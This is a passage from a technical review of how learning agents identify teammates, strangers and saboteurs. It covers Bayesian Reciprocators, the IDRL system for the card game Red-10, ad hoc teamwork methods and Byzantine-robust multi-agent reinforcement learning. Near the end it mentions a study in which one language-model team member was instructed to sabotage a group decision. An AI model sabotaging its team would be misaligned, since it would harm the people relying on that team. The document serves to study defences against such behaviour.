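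*U<sub>i</sub>* = *R<sub>i</sub>* + Σ<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> *B<sub>ij</sub>* × *R<sub>j</sub>*

Here *R<sub>i</sub>* is the agent's own payoff, *R<sub>j</sub>* is the payoff of player *j*, and *B<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability the agent assigns to *j* being another Bayesian Reciprocator. The agent therefore gives weight to another player's payoff only to the extent that it believes that player follows the same conditional rule. It starts with *B<sub>ij</sub>* = 0.5, which makes it inclined to cooperate with a stranger.

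Suppose Bob, a Bayesian Reciprocator, can give up 1 point so that Alice gets 3, and Alice then has the same choice. Giving is worth 3*B* − 1 to Bob, where *B* is the probability he assigns to Alice being a Bayesian Reciprocator too, so he gives only if *B* is above one third. This report's own calculation starts *B* at 0.5, splits the remaining probability equally between selfish and altruistic, and assumes that each type makes the opposite move by accident 10% of the time. If Bob gives and Alice keeps her point, *B* falls to 0.17 and he stops giving. If Bob keeps his point and Alice then keeps hers, *B* rises to 0.64, because a Bayesian Reciprocator would also have refused someone who had just refused her.

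To make this distinction, Bob must work out what Alice believes about him. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid the growing stack of models in Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's approach by assuming that players know which events they have both seen. Bob can then calculate Alice's beliefs from that shared record.

They tested this player in populations of ten, in games whose payoffs and available actions changed every time, so no fixed sequence of moves could serve as a signal. It became the most common type when each pair met at least three times. In nine-round games, it outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of actions went wrong. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it sustained cooperation at two to three times the error rate at which tit-for-tat and similar strategies broke down.

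None of the rivals that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues list used a recognition sequence, so these results do not show which method would win a direct contest.

### Strangers, noise and deception

A recognition sequence works only between programs that already share it. Southampton's ordinary members defected against every stranger, including those that would have cooperated for the whole match. The uninformed side in a hidden-role game usually cannot use a passphrase this way, because its opponents would know the passphrase too. A Bayesian Reciprocator can cooperate with a partner it has never met, but its judgement of that partner depends on which types of player it considers. It also favours partners that are similar to it over partners that are kind, so it stops valuing a partner's welfare as it becomes sure that the partner is an unconditional altruist.

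When moves are noisy, a program that identifies teammates only by their opening moves can mistake a teammate for an opponent for the rest of the match. A Bayesian Reciprocator keeps updating its belief about the other player, so later moves can correct an early mistake. It copes less well when players see different things. In a test where players met only once and judged one another mainly from watching others, selfish players won once observers misperceived 7.5% of actions. The players still believed that they had all seen the same events. This is a serious limitation for hidden-role games, where players normally have private information.

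Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake the Bayesian Reciprocator's signal without adopting its behaviour, because the behaviour is the signal. An impostor who copies a short opening can defect right after it, while one facing a Bayesian Reciprocator must keep giving up points to cooperate. But an impostor can cooperate for a while and then stop. In the example with Bob and Alice, if Bob gives every time and Alice gives three times before keeping her point, his belief about her falls only from 0.666 to 0.664, because he treats the refusal as an accident. She can refuse four times in a row before he stops giving. Bob considers only three types of player, and none of them cooperates early in order to betray him later, so he cannot suspect Alice of doing this.

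## Simulation: a trained classifier of teammates in the card game Red-10

The Bayesian Reciprocator can recognise only the types of player its designers gave it. A neural network can instead learn how teammates and opponents behave from many games in which the experimenter knows everyone's side. *IDRL* (Han, Liu and Li, 2022) described such a system for Red-10, and Han and colleagues published a longer journal version in 2023. IDRL stands for identity detection reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error, guided by rewards.

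One part of IDRL estimates who the agent's teammates are. Another part then chooses cards as if that estimate were correct, so it can use methods developed for games with known sides.

### The rules and the starting odds

Four players receive 13 cards each from a standard deck. Anyone dealt a red ten (hearts or diamonds) is a Landlord, and the others are Peasants. The first player to get rid of all their cards wins for their side.

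One player leads with a single card, a pair, a run of at least five cards or some other combination. Each player in turn then passes, plays a higher combination of the same type or plays a bomb, which is four of a kind. After three passes in a row, the next player can lead with any combination.

A player can help a teammate by passing, so that the teammate keeps the lead. *DouZero* (Zha, Xie and colleagues, 2021) describes a player in the related game DouDizhu who leads a low single card to help a teammate win. But a player may also pass because they have nothing higher, and everyone has to beat other players' cards at times to get rid of their own. A single move is therefore weak evidence of a player's side.

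A player's own hand determines the starting odds. The probabilities in this table and the later worked examples about Red-10 are original calculations.

| Red tens in own hand | Number of teammates | Chance that any one other player is a teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 0 |
| One | One | 0.333 |
| None | One (probability 0.684) or two (0.316) | 0.439 |

If a player has no red ten, both are among the 39 cards held by the other three players, who have 13 each. The probability that a given one of those three has neither red ten is 26/39 × 25/38, or 0.439.

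Unlike in The Resistance, usually neither side knows who its members are at the start. The exception is a player with both red tens, who knows that everyone else is an opponent. When a player plays a red ten, everyone learns that this player is a Landlord, and whoever holds the other red ten then knows which side each of the four players is on. In the preprint, Han and colleagues note that players can hide their side by keeping their red tens until near the end.

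### The relation network

The relation network gives an agent a confidence level for each of the other three players. Its input includes the agent's hand, the cards it has not seen, what each player has played and how many cards each has left. It also includes the suits of the tens the agent has held and of those others have played. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which reads a sequence and keeps a running summary of it, processes the last 20 plays. Further layers combine this summary with the rest of the input to produce the three confidence levels.

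During training, the computer knows who was dealt the red tens. It compares each confidence level with the truth, 1 for a teammate and 0 for an opponent, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference. Suppose that in some situation a player turns out to be a teammate with probability *p*. If the network always gives the confidence level *c* in that situation, its average error is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*²

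This is smallest when *c* = *p*, so training on enough examples should produce well-calibrated confidence levels. The network learns the connection between behaviour and sides directly, so nobody has to specify how often a Landlord passes or beats a teammate's card.

Han and colleagues plot the agents' confidence levels over individual games. In one game, agents 0 and 2 have one red ten each. When agent 0 plays its red ten, agent 2's confidence in agent 0 quickly approaches 1 and its confidence in the others approaches 0. Agent 2 can work this out from the rules alone, but agent 0 still has to identify its partner from behaviour. Its confidence in agent 2 rises gradually while its confidence in the other two falls. Agent 0's inference is helped by the fact that the other three agents now know its side and can treat it accordingly.

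In a second game, agent 1 has both red tens and plays neither for a long time. The other agents still gradually lose confidence in agent 1, which suggests that the network can detect competitive play without seeing a red ten.

In a third, agent 0 plays a black ten, and a Peasant becomes much more confident that agent 0 is a teammate. Counting cards would justify only a small rise. At the start of a game, learning that one of a player's cards is a black ten raises the probability that the player is a Peasant's teammate from 0.439 to 0.462. The rest of the rise may come from how the agents tend to play, since an agent with two tens might have played them as a pair.

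### The danger network and the choice to cooperate

Han and colleagues argue that trusting an opponent does little harm while everyone has many cards, but can lose the game near the end. They therefore trained a second network, the danger network, to produce a trust threshold called the risk ratio. The agent cooperates with each player whose confidence level is above the risk ratio and competes with the rest.

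The danger network has the same structure as the relation network, but it is trained to predict the fraction of the game that has passed. If a game ends after *T* steps, the target at step *t* is *t*/*T*, which contains no information about harm. An agent doesn't know *T* while it is playing, so the network has to estimate this fraction from clues such as the number of cards left, and the estimate serves as the initial risk ratio.

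### Four sets of policies

Choosing whether to cooperate or compete with each of three players gives eight possible combinations. IDRL sorts these into four team patterns, which Han and colleagues write as the sides of the players in order round the table, with 1 for a Landlord and 0 for a Peasant:

- 1100 has two pairs of teammates, who sit next to each other.
- 1010 has two pairs of teammates, who sit opposite each other.
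- 1000 has one player against three.
- 0000 has all four players on the same side.

Each pattern has its own set of policies. The last pattern never occurs in a real deal, but an agent uses it when deciding to cooperate with everyone. If all four players won together, every move would earn the same reward, so the policies for this pattern must be trained on some other signal, which Han and colleagues do not describe.

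They trained all four sets before the other two networks, using deep Monte Carlo, the method behind Zha and colleagues' DouDizhu program, DouZero. The program plays a game to the end, records the result, and trains a network to predict that result from each move and the position in which it was made. In later games, it usually plays the move with the best prediction, but makes a random move 1% of the time to explore alternatives. Because the network takes a description of the move as part of its input, it can judge moves it has rarely seen, which is useful in a game with about 27,000 possible combinations of cards.

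In the last stage of training, the relation and danger networks learn from what Han and colleagues call an intrinsic reward:

*r*<sup>int</sup> = Σ*Q<sub>i</sub>* − λ × Loss

*Q<sub>i</sub>* is the result agent *i* can expect from its chosen move, and the sum covers all agents and steps. Loss is the combined error of the relation and danger networks. The constant λ, set to 0.15, sets the weight of accuracy relative to winning.

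This stage can make the confidence levels less accurate. If overstating its confidence in some players helps an agent win often enough, training will reinforce the overstatement. A confidence level of 0.6 may then no longer mean a 60% chance, and the risk ratio may no longer match the fraction of the game that has passed. Han and colleagues do not report results for a version without this stage, so its effect is unknown.

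### Results against other programs

Han and colleagues compared IDRL with six alternatives. In each comparison, one method controlled a single player and the other controlled the remaining three for 50,000 deals, and then the methods swapped. The researchers repeated this process four times.

| Opponent | How it works | IDRL's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field learning | Responds to the average effect of the other players | 54.8% |
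| Off-policy AIRL | Learns from games that IDRL's policies played with public sides | 57.5% |
| CQL | Divides its hand into combinations, then chooses one; designed for DouDizhu | 65.0% |
| DouZero | Uses deep Monte Carlo; designed for DouDizhu | 71.9% |
| Random play | Chooses any legal move | 72.1% |
| RLCard | Follows simple fixed rules | 85.2% |

IDRL won more than half its games against every opponent. Mean-field learning came closest to matching it, although that method averages over the other players instead of estimating each one's side. This suggests that a program can play Red-10 fairly well without working out who its teammates are.

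DouZero did no better against IDRL than random play did, so IDRL's result against it is less impressive than it looks. Zha and colleagues designed DouZero for DouDizhu, a three-player game in which the sides are public, and it was the strongest DouDizhu program available in 2021. It ranked first among 344 programs on a public leaderboard and overtook CQL within half a day of training. In Red-10, however, CQL did better against IDRL than DouZero did, so a program's strength at DouDizhu is a poor guide to how well its adapted version plays Red-10.

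The 72.1% against random play also seems low for a strong program. One reason may be that the single player in these matches nearly always had a teammate controlled by the rival method. An IDRL agent among random players would usually have depended on a teammate who played at random.

### Where the advantage came from

For the match against mean-field learning, Han and colleagues also had each method control a whole side, and they separated the results by team pattern. The shares of deals in this table are calculated from the rules.

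| Team pattern | Share of deals | IDRL as Peasants | IDRL as Landlords | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners next to each other | 51% | 57.7% | 52.0% | 54.8% |
| Partners opposite each other | 25% | 52.4% | 43.3% | 47.8% |
| One Landlord against three Peasants | 24% | 87.7% | 40.3% | 64.0% |

IDRL lost slightly more than half its games when partners sat opposite each other. In the preprint, Han and colleagues explain that an opponent always plays between partners seated this way, which makes it hard for them to cooperate even if they recognise each other. The other pair faces the same difficulty, so the seating may explain why recognising a partner was less useful, but not why IDRL did worse than its opponent.

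IDRL's largest advantage came in games with a single Landlord. It won 40.3% of its games as the lone Landlord, while mean-field learning won 12.3%. A lone Landlord holds both red tens and knows from the start that everyone else is an opponent, so inferring sides from behaviour could have helped IDRL only when it played the three Peasants. The two methods faced different opponents, so these results do not show how much of the gap came from better Landlords and how much from better Peasants. A match with mean-field learning on both sides would help separate the two.

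Han and colleagues also tested IDRL against a version that kept the deep Monte Carlo policy but had no relation or danger network. The full system won 71.9% of the games. They take this as evidence that identification is important, but the stripped-down version may also have lacked basic information. The suits of the tens are among the listed inputs of the relation and danger networks but not of the policy network, which appears to count cards by rank only. A program with only the policy network's inputs couldn't tell a red ten from a black one, even in its own hand, so it might not know which side it was on. Part of the full system's advantage could therefore come from seeing the suits, which requires no inference from behaviour. Giving the suits to the stripped-down version as well would test this.

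The danger network made a smaller difference. Han and colleagues replaced it with a fixed threshold and played the full system against the result:

| Fixed threshold | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system's win rate | 53.6% | 54.7% | 56.1% | 54.6% | 53.4% |

The preprint did not include the threshold of 0.5, so its results ranged only from 53.4% to 54.7%. The journal version describes a threshold of 0.5 as equivalent to a model based on Bayes–Nash equilibrium, in which players have private information and each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. But a threshold of 0.5 treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, which does not make the players' strategies best replies to one another.

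A threshold of 0.5 did worse than both 0.4 and 0.6, which is also odd, since a threshold between two others would normally perform about as well as they do. A difference of one or two percentage points between these versions may therefore mean little. Giving the relation and danger networks three, five or six hidden layers instead of four changed the results by at most one point.

### The comparison with human players

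Han and colleagues write that IDRL plays at the level of top human players and that the relation network identifies sides as well as those players do, but neither version of the work reports a test with people. Their evidence is the plotted games, in which the network's confidence levels change plausibly, and a bias they believe human players share. They do not report how often the network is right or whether its confidence levels are well calibrated.

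The comparison with DouZero also fails to show that IDRL plays Red-10 as well as people do. Zha and colleagues report that DouZero surpassed DeltaDou, an earlier program that had matched top human players at DouDizhu. This is indirect evidence that DouZero is strong at DouDizhu, where players know who is on their side. But Red-10 is a different game, and the adapted DouZero performed about as well as random play there.

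Researchers could test the claim by having people and the relation network predict the teams in the same unfinished games, then comparing both sets of predictions with the actual teams.

The only table of confidence levels covers 1,000 deals in which one agent had both red tens and therefore no teammates, so every confidence level should be zero. The averages were 0.456% for the player before the agent, 0.451% for the player opposite and 0.029% for the player after it. The journal version lists these figures as percentages, while the preprint lists them as proportions (0.00456, 0.00451 and 0.00029). The network had learned the rule correctly, but this was an easy test because the agent's own hand contained the answer.

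### Suspicion of the next player

When there is little evidence about anyone's side, the relation network tends to rate the player just before the agent as more likely to be a teammate, and the player just after as less likely. The next player is the first who can beat the agent's card, and Han and colleagues suggest that the network wrongly treats this as a sign of hostility. The player before the agent can respond only after two others have had a turn, so that player's moves look less like a reaction to the agent. Han and colleagues add that human players have the same tendency, but give no data.

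The cards are dealt at random, so a teammate is equally likely to be in any of the other three seats. Players on either side have to beat someone's card to get rid of their own cards. An observer who allowed for this would start out equally suspicious of all three seats.

The bias is also surprising because the relation network was trained on the players' true sides. If it consistently underrated the next player, the squared-error training should correct this, because the errors would not average out over many games. The intrinsic reward may have reintroduced the bias, since treating the next player as an opponent could sometimes help an agent win. The network may also have needed more training. Han and colleagues did not test either explanation.

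When partners A and B sit next to each other and A plays just before B, the bias tends to make B trust A and A suspect B. B may then help A without getting help in return.

The opposite mistake, taking an opponent for a teammate, can reinforce itself. In the preprint, Han and colleagues note that an agent may mistake an opponent's move for kindness and respond kindly, which makes the opponent more cooperative too. For example, an opponent may pass only because they have no higher card. The agent becomes more confident that the opponent is a teammate and passes in return, which the opponent then takes as a sign that they are teammates. Han and colleagues suggest adding a way to prevent this, but the journal version does not mention the problem.

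### Competing with everyone late in the game

As a game goes on, the risk ratio rises above IDRL's confidence in any player whose side is still unclear, and IDRL then competes with that player. Suppose the risk ratio equals the fraction of the game played, and a Peasant has learned nothing since the deal. The Peasant's confidence in each of the other players is 0.439, so it cooperates with all three for the first 44% of the game and competes with them afterwards. A Landlord with one red ten would make the same switch a third of the way through.

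In one game that Han and colleagues plot, agent 0 has both red tens and never plays them. The other three players, the Peasants, are teammates. At first, each Peasant cooperates with the player before it and the player opposite, but all three end up competing with everyone, including one another. Han and colleagues present this as a sensible precaution against helping an opponent, but it also means each Peasant mistakes two teammates for opponents.

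A risk ratio set by how much of the game has passed gives the right trust threshold only if a false positive is a third as harmful as a false negative when a quarter of the game has passed, and nine times as harmful when 90% has passed.

Near the end of a game, the correct threshold can be very different. Suppose an unidentified player has one card left, and the agent can lead a low card that would let this player win. The agent then wins only if the player is a teammate, which has probability *c*. Let *w* be the agent's chance of winning if it does something else, and assume that *w* doesn't depend on which side the player is on. The agent should lead the low card if *c* is greater than *w*.

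The threshold therefore depends on how well the agent is doing. An agent with poor cards and a 20% chance of winning should take the risk at a confidence of 0.4. If 95% of the game is over, a risk ratio based on elapsed time would require a confidence of 0.95. Training on the intrinsic reward could partly correct this, but the plotted risk ratios still rise as the game goes on.

Unplayed cards can also help identify teammates late in the game. Suppose the three players other than a given Peasant have one, six and eight cards left, and no red ten has appeared. Both red tens must be among these 15 cards. Based on card counts alone, the player with one card is a Landlord with probability 2/15 and a fellow Peasant with probability 13/15 (0.867). The probability of a fellow Peasant is lower if Landlords tend to keep their red tens until last. Still, the player closest to winning may well be a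 teammate, and an agent that competes with every unidentified player would try to stop them.

### Teams that cannot exist

IDRL compares each confidence level with the risk ratio separately, without checking whether the resulting team is possible. A Peasant always has one or two teammates, and a Landlord with one red ten always has exactly one. An agent that knows only its own hand should therefore never conclude that it has three teammates, or that it has none unless it holds both red tens. Yet when nobody's side is clear, IDRL tends to switch from treating several players as teammates to treating no one as a teammate.

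A joint belief would rule out these combinations and represent how the players' sides depend on each other. At the start of a game, two given players are both teammates of a Peasant only if the third has both red tens, which has probability 0.105. Multiplying the two separate confidence levels of 0.439 gives 0.192, almost twice as high. The relation network could learn to adjust each confidence level correctly as evidence about the other players comes in, but three separate numbers can't represent this dependence.

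Later systems for hidden-role games have considered all the players' roles together. *CSP4SDG* (2025) describes a method that first removes every assignment of roles that contradicts established facts, then uses less certain evidence to favour some of those that remain. In Red-10, the first step would eliminate any assignment in which a Landlord with one red ten had no partner.

*Optimizing strategy selection in hidden role games* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepBayes, a program for five-player Avalon that combines a similar idea with a trained network. The network proposes complete role assignments based on past play, while a separate Bayesian method updates the probability that each player is an opponent. DeepBayes uses both to choose its actions, and it won more often than the strong programs it was compared with. This does not show how much better IDRL would do with a joint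 belief, because the two programs play different games and choose actions differently.

### Learning from known sides

Training the relation network also requires knowing every player's true side. This information is easy to get in a simulation, and in many card games people could collect it by showing their hands at the end. It is harder to get in some of the situations Han and colleagues hope to address, such as a self-driving car judging whether surrounding drivers will give way or compete for a lane. Drivers do not report their intentions afterwards, and those intentions can change along the way, whereas a player's side in Red-10 is fixed by the deal.

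IDRL's agents trained through self-play, so the relation network may have learned to recognise habits that other players do not share. Han and colleagues tested IDRL against other programs, but they measured only how often it won, and the confidence levels they plotted come from games between IDRL agents. The results therefore do not show how well the network can identify an unfamiliar teammate, which is the problem that methods for ad hoc teamwork address.

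## Simulation: teams that may contain a stranger or a saboteur

Researchers who study ad hoc teamwork usually assume that unfamiliar partners share a goal, as when rescue robots from different makers search the same disaster site. Their results therefore show how well an agent can recognise a stranger when nobody is trying to mislead it. More recent experiments have added partners with their own goals and partners that sabotage the team.

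### Choosing from a library of known partners

*Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2016) describes PLASTIC, an approach for an agent that has worked with other teammates before. The agent keeps a library of past partners and assigns each a probability of matching the current one. Whenever a teammate acts, the agent shifts probability towards the entries that best predicted the action.

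PLASTIC has two versions. PLASTIC-Model stores a model of each past partner's behaviour. It plans by simulating possible futures, and each simulation draws one partner from the library according to the current probabilities, so the plan accounts for several possible partners. PLASTIC-Policy stores a policy for playing with each past team and always follows the one for the most likely team.

A new partner is rarely identical to an old one, which causes trouble for Bayes' rule. If the most similar model gives zero probability to a single action that the partner then takes, Bayes' rule eliminates that model for good. Barrett and colleagues therefore used a gentler update:

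new weight ∝ old weight × (1 − η × (1 − P(action | model)))

With η set to its maximum of 0.5, one failed prediction can do no more than halve a model's weight. The agent also learns more slowly. Suppose one model gives every observed action a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3. After five actions, Bayes' rule assigns 0.996 to the first model, while the gentler rule assigns it 0.87. (This and the later worked examples are original calculations.)

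The gentler rule can also favour an overconfident model over the correct one. Suppose a teammate goes left 70% of the time and right 30%. Over ten moves, seven left and three right, the correct model keeps 8.8% of its weight, while a model that predicts "left" with certainty keeps 12.5%. The rule may therefore fail to converge on the true model when a teammate acts partly at random, although Barrett and colleagues write that it will converge if the library contains that model.

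PLASTIC-Model was tested in a pursuit game, where four predators try to trap a prey on a grid. When the agent knew how its teammates behaved, planning around them worked much better than copying them. With one type of teammate on a 20 × 20 grid, the team caught the prey 14.5 times in 500 steps when the agent planned and 2.6 times when it copied. The tests also included unfamiliar teams written by independent developers, more than 40 in the pursuit game and seven in simulated football. The agent found enough similarities between these teams and its past partners to adapt quickly.

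### Identifying a team from partial observations

PLASTIC's agent could see the whole grid and everything its teammates did. The agent in *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) sees only a 5 × 5 area around itself and isn't told which actions its teammates chose, even during training.

The agent first practises with each known combination of team and task, learning a policy for each and recording its own actions and observations, labelled by combination. A recurrent neural network (one with a memory, like the LSTM in IDRL) then learns from these records to output a probability for each combination. In a new game, the agent chooses its actions from a mixture of the learned policies, weighted by these probabilities.

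The researchers used two games. In level-based foraging, agents must work together to collect food too heavy for one of them, and in predator–prey, they must surround a moving target. Each team followed one of three strategies. Some tasks specified the direction from which each member had to approach the target, and others left it open. In each trial, the agent replaced a random member of an existing team. The table shows the average number of steps needed to finish on a 10 × 10 grid, which has almost a million states.

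| Game and what the agent must identify | Original teammate | Agent told the team and task | RecBayes | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging: team | 11.5 | 15.7 | 19.3 | 230.2 |
| Foraging: task | 9.3 | 33.7 | 66.5 | 411.8 |
| Foraging: both | 10.3 | 26.7 | 37.4 | 339.0 |
| Predator–prey: team | 42.2 | 31.8 | 32.7 | 271.1 |
| Predator–prey: task | 12.1 | 17.5 | 78.7 | 457.7 |
| Predator–prey: both | 25.0 | 25.0 | 26.3 | 353.0 |

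Ribeiro and colleagues scaled these results so that random moves score 0 and the original teammate scores 1. Across 12 settings, including the 7 × 7 grids, this version of RecBayes scored above 0.90 in 10, and a second version, built on a different learning method, did so in 11. Random play is so slow that even a slow agent can score high on this scale. In the worst case, RecBayes scored 0.85 while taking more than four times as long as an agent that knew the task.

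The classifier identified tasks more easily than teams, but the agent lost more time when it had to identify the task. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that certainty about the task matters more than certainty about the team. Mixing policies may also slow the agent, since one that alternates between approaching from the north and from the west may do neither well.

RecBayes does not cover partners outside its library, and Ribeiro and colleagues did not test any. Its probabilities must add up to one across the known combinations, so it cannot indicate that a partner matches none of them. If every team in the library is loyal, the agent will treat a team containing a saboteur as the loyal team it most resembles.

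### When agents model their partners without being told to

PLASTIC and RecBayes have a separate component for identifying partners. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) investigated whether an agent would learn to identify partners without such a component. They trained recurrent agents in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup together. Partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served. The agent could choose which job its partner did, and it was rewarded for the soup, not for predictions about the partner.

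The researchers used linear probes to find out what the agents had learned. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal state as input and predicts a fact, in this case the partner's speed at one of the jobs. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but their accuracy improved as the agent spent time with its partner.

The probes were most accurate for agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign them jobs. They were much less accurate for agents that had trained with the same range of partners but could not assign them jobs. Accuracy for this second group was even lower than for agents that had trained with a single partner and had no need to tell partners apart. Some information about a partner therefore seems to enter an agent's memory just because the partner affects what happens, so a successful probe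 does not prove that the agent uses that information.

The agents' behaviour is better evidence of that. They tended to give each partner the job that partner was faster at. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through a game for one with the opposite strengths, soup production fell and then recovered as the agent reassigned the work.

Control over the partner may not be essential. In another experiment, agents could not see their partners or assign them jobs, and the partners varied in how often they acted at random. Agents trained with varied partners still delivered an average of 9.4 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.1 for agents without memory. An agent that recognises a poor partner can benefit by doing more of the work itself. Mon-Williams and colleagues also found that agents much faster than their partners had less incentive to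 model them and settled on one way of playing with everybody. Agents therefore seem to learn about their partners when the knowledge would change what they do.

### Partners with other goals

Even a skilled partner is no help to an agent if it has a different goal. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) extended ad hoc teamwork to partners whose goals may not overlap with the agent's. In one of its games, two agents on a grid can earn 1 point each by meeting at a corner that both value. An agent can also earn 0.2 points alone by going to a tile in the centre. An agent that reaches a corner or the centre tile cannot move again.

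If *c* is the agent's confidence that its partner will meet it at a corner, going there is worth *c*, and the agent should go if *c* is above 0.2. This trust threshold is low, but it still matters. When the partner shared none of the agent's goals, agents trained by standard reinforcement learning chose the central tile less than 30% of the time. When the partner did share goals, agents gave up on cooperation somewhat too often under every method tested.

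The researchers' own method, GRILL, learns which goal to pursue separately from how to reach it. In a foraging game with three kinds of fruit, it pursued a worthwhile goal more than 90% of the time. Each partner displayed a cue to its goals, and the researchers varied how reliable that cue was. Adding a component that learned to predict the partner's actions raised the average score by 5.5% when the cue was fairly accurate, 95.2% when it was very noisy and 142.6% when there was no cue. Hidden-role games are like the case with no cue, since no player displays a reliable sign of their side.

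### A teammate under hostile control

These partners were not trying to harm the agent. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, considered teams in which an adversary might control one member. In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" failure is one in which a component may behave in any way and the other components do not know which one has failed.

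At the start of each game, every agent *i* receives a random type θ<sub>*i*</sub>, which is 0 if the agent is loyal and 1 if it is compromised. At most one agent is compromised, and often none is. An adversary controls the compromised agent for the whole game and tries to minimise the team's reward. Each loyal agent has a belief P(θ | *H*), the probability of each assignment of types given its history *H*, and its policy depends on this belief. A separate probability for each teammate is enough to determine this joint belief, because at most one agent is compromised.

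Let *V*<sub>θ</sub> be the team's expected reward when the types are θ. The loyal agents look for the policy π that achieves

max<sub>π</sub> Σ<sub>θ</sub> P(θ | *H*) × min<sub>adversary</sub> *V*<sub>θ</sub>

The adversary makes the most damaging reply to the team's policy, as in a hidden-role equilibrium. Li and colleagues call the solution an *ex interim* equilibrium because the agents decide after seeing some evidence. An *ex ante* equilibrium uses only the prior P(θ), so the agents must keep the same compromise between cooperation and defence for the whole game.

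They prove that, as a game goes on indefinitely, the *ex interim* policy does at least as well as the *ex ante* one against a worst-case adversary. The proof assumes that beliefs converge on the true types. This assumption would fail if the adversary behaved exactly like a loyal agent, but the adversary would do no damage while behaving that way. The result doesn't cover the early part of a game, when an adversary may attack before anyone suspects it.

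### Training a team to expect an adversary

In half of the training games, every agent was loyal, and in the rest the adversary controlled one agent chosen at random. Li and colleagues updated the adversary more often than the team, so the team always learned against an opponent that had largely adapted to it. They trained a recurrent network on the agents' true types to produce the beliefs, much as IDRL trained its relation network. For the final tests, they froze the team's policies and trained a new adversary to exploit them.

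They compared their method, EIR-MAPPO, with several others based on different assumptions about teammates. The tests were a simple matrix game, level-based foraging and the video game StarCraft II, where four soldiers, one of whom could be compromised, fought three computer-controlled enemies.

| Method | Assumption about teammates | Play under attack in StarCraft |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | All are loyal | Showed no useful tactics |
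| M3DDPG | Any of them may act harmfully | Followed the adversary away from the battle |
| EAR-MAPPO | There is a fixed chance of an adversary | Sometimes retreated well, but divided its fire |
| EIR-MAPPO | The chance changes with the evidence | Protected weak soldiers and concentrated its fire |
| True Type | The agents are told who is compromised | Played much like EIR-MAPPO |

In one game, the adversary advanced, and two damaged soldiers controlled by EAR-MAPPO retreated as if an ally were coming to help. This false positive exposed another weak soldier, which the enemy immediately killed.

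In all three games, EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest reward possible under attack and did about as well as True Type. When everyone was loyal, it cooperated about as well as MAPPO. The researchers also tested the methods with agents that acted at random, agents with corrupted observations and adversaries trained against other teams. Averaged over all these disturbances, EIR-MAPPO beat the other methods by 5.8% in the matrix game, 5.9% in foraging and 25.5% in StarCraft.

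It is less clear that explicit beliefs produced this advantage. EAR-MAPPO was meant to be the same method without beliefs, but in the published settings neither method's policy network has memory and only the belief network is recurrent, so removing the beliefs seems to have removed the agent's memory too. A recurrent version of EAR-MAPPO would be a fairer comparison, because Mon-Williams and colleagues' results suggest that an agent with memory might have learned to recognise an adversary without explicit beliefs.

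The beliefs also depend on how common adversaries were in training. Suppose a teammate does something that is four times as likely from an adversary as from a loyal agent. An observer who starts with even odds will be 80% sure that the teammate is an adversary. If only 1% of teammates are adversaries, the correct figure is about 4%. A team trained to expect frequent sabotage may therefore suspect too many loyal partners.

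### Identify first, or hedge

An agent that is unsure about its partner can try to work out who the partner is and then commit to the best response. *ReCollab* (2025), which uses language models to recognise partners, frames the problem as inferring the teammate's type quickly and accurately, then using the policy that suits it. Alternatively, the agent can hedge by choosing an action that is acceptable with any partner.

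In Li and colleagues' matrix game, two agents play 100 rounds, and the current state determines whether they need to choose the same action or different ones. Suppose each success is worth one point and loyal agents share a convention about which action each agent plays. An agent that chooses at random succeeds half the time with any partner. An agent that follows the convention succeeds every time with a loyal partner and never with a saboteur who knows the convention.

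| Plan | Points with a loyal partner | Points with a saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the convention | 100 | 0 |
| Always choose at random | 50 | 50 |
| Follow the convention until it fails once, then choose at random | 100 | 49.5 |

The last plan is almost as safe as hedging and gives up no points if the partner is loyal. The saboteur can't defeat it by waiting, because every round of good behaviour gives the team a point. But if a loyal partner makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, the agent will usually stop trusting it at some stage, and the expected score falls to 81, compared with 99 if the agent ignored the mistakes. An agent that keeps updating its belief about the partner can avoid most of this loss.

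Identification works best when saboteurs reveal themselves before doing much damage and with plenty of the game left. With loyal partners, its drawbacks are the time the agent takes to recognise them, which ranged from almost nothing to about 60 extra steps in the RecBayes results above, and any false negatives.

Hedging is better when one mistake could decide the game or when a saboteur can gain by behaving well until the stakes are high. But an agent that hedges gives up part of the benefit of cooperation every time, even when nobody is disloyal. In the matrix game it loses half the points, and in Taylor-Davies and colleagues' corner game it gets 0.2 instead of 1. Hedging can also prevent the agent from learning who is disloyal, because a saboteur gains nothing by breaking a convention that the agent is not following and so may never reveal itself.

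Mixing policies, as RecBayes does, does not necessarily protect an agent against misidentifying its team. Suppose an agent is 70% sure which of two teams it has joined, and each policy works only with the right team. Following the likelier policy succeeds 70% of the time, but choosing between the policies at random, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, succeeds 58% of the time. For that protection, the agent needs an action that works reasonably well with both teams. PLASTIC-Model can find such an action, if one exists, because it plans for several partners at once.

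A group can also hedge against a saboteur by giving everyone's opinion some weight. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) tested teams of language models on survival exercises, in which they had to agree on a ranking of useful items. One member received the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the result, yet the team's performance hardly suffered. The paper suggests that seeking consensus diluted the saboteur's influence. It also diluted experts' advice, so a team that protects itself this way makes poor use of its best member when everyone is loyal.

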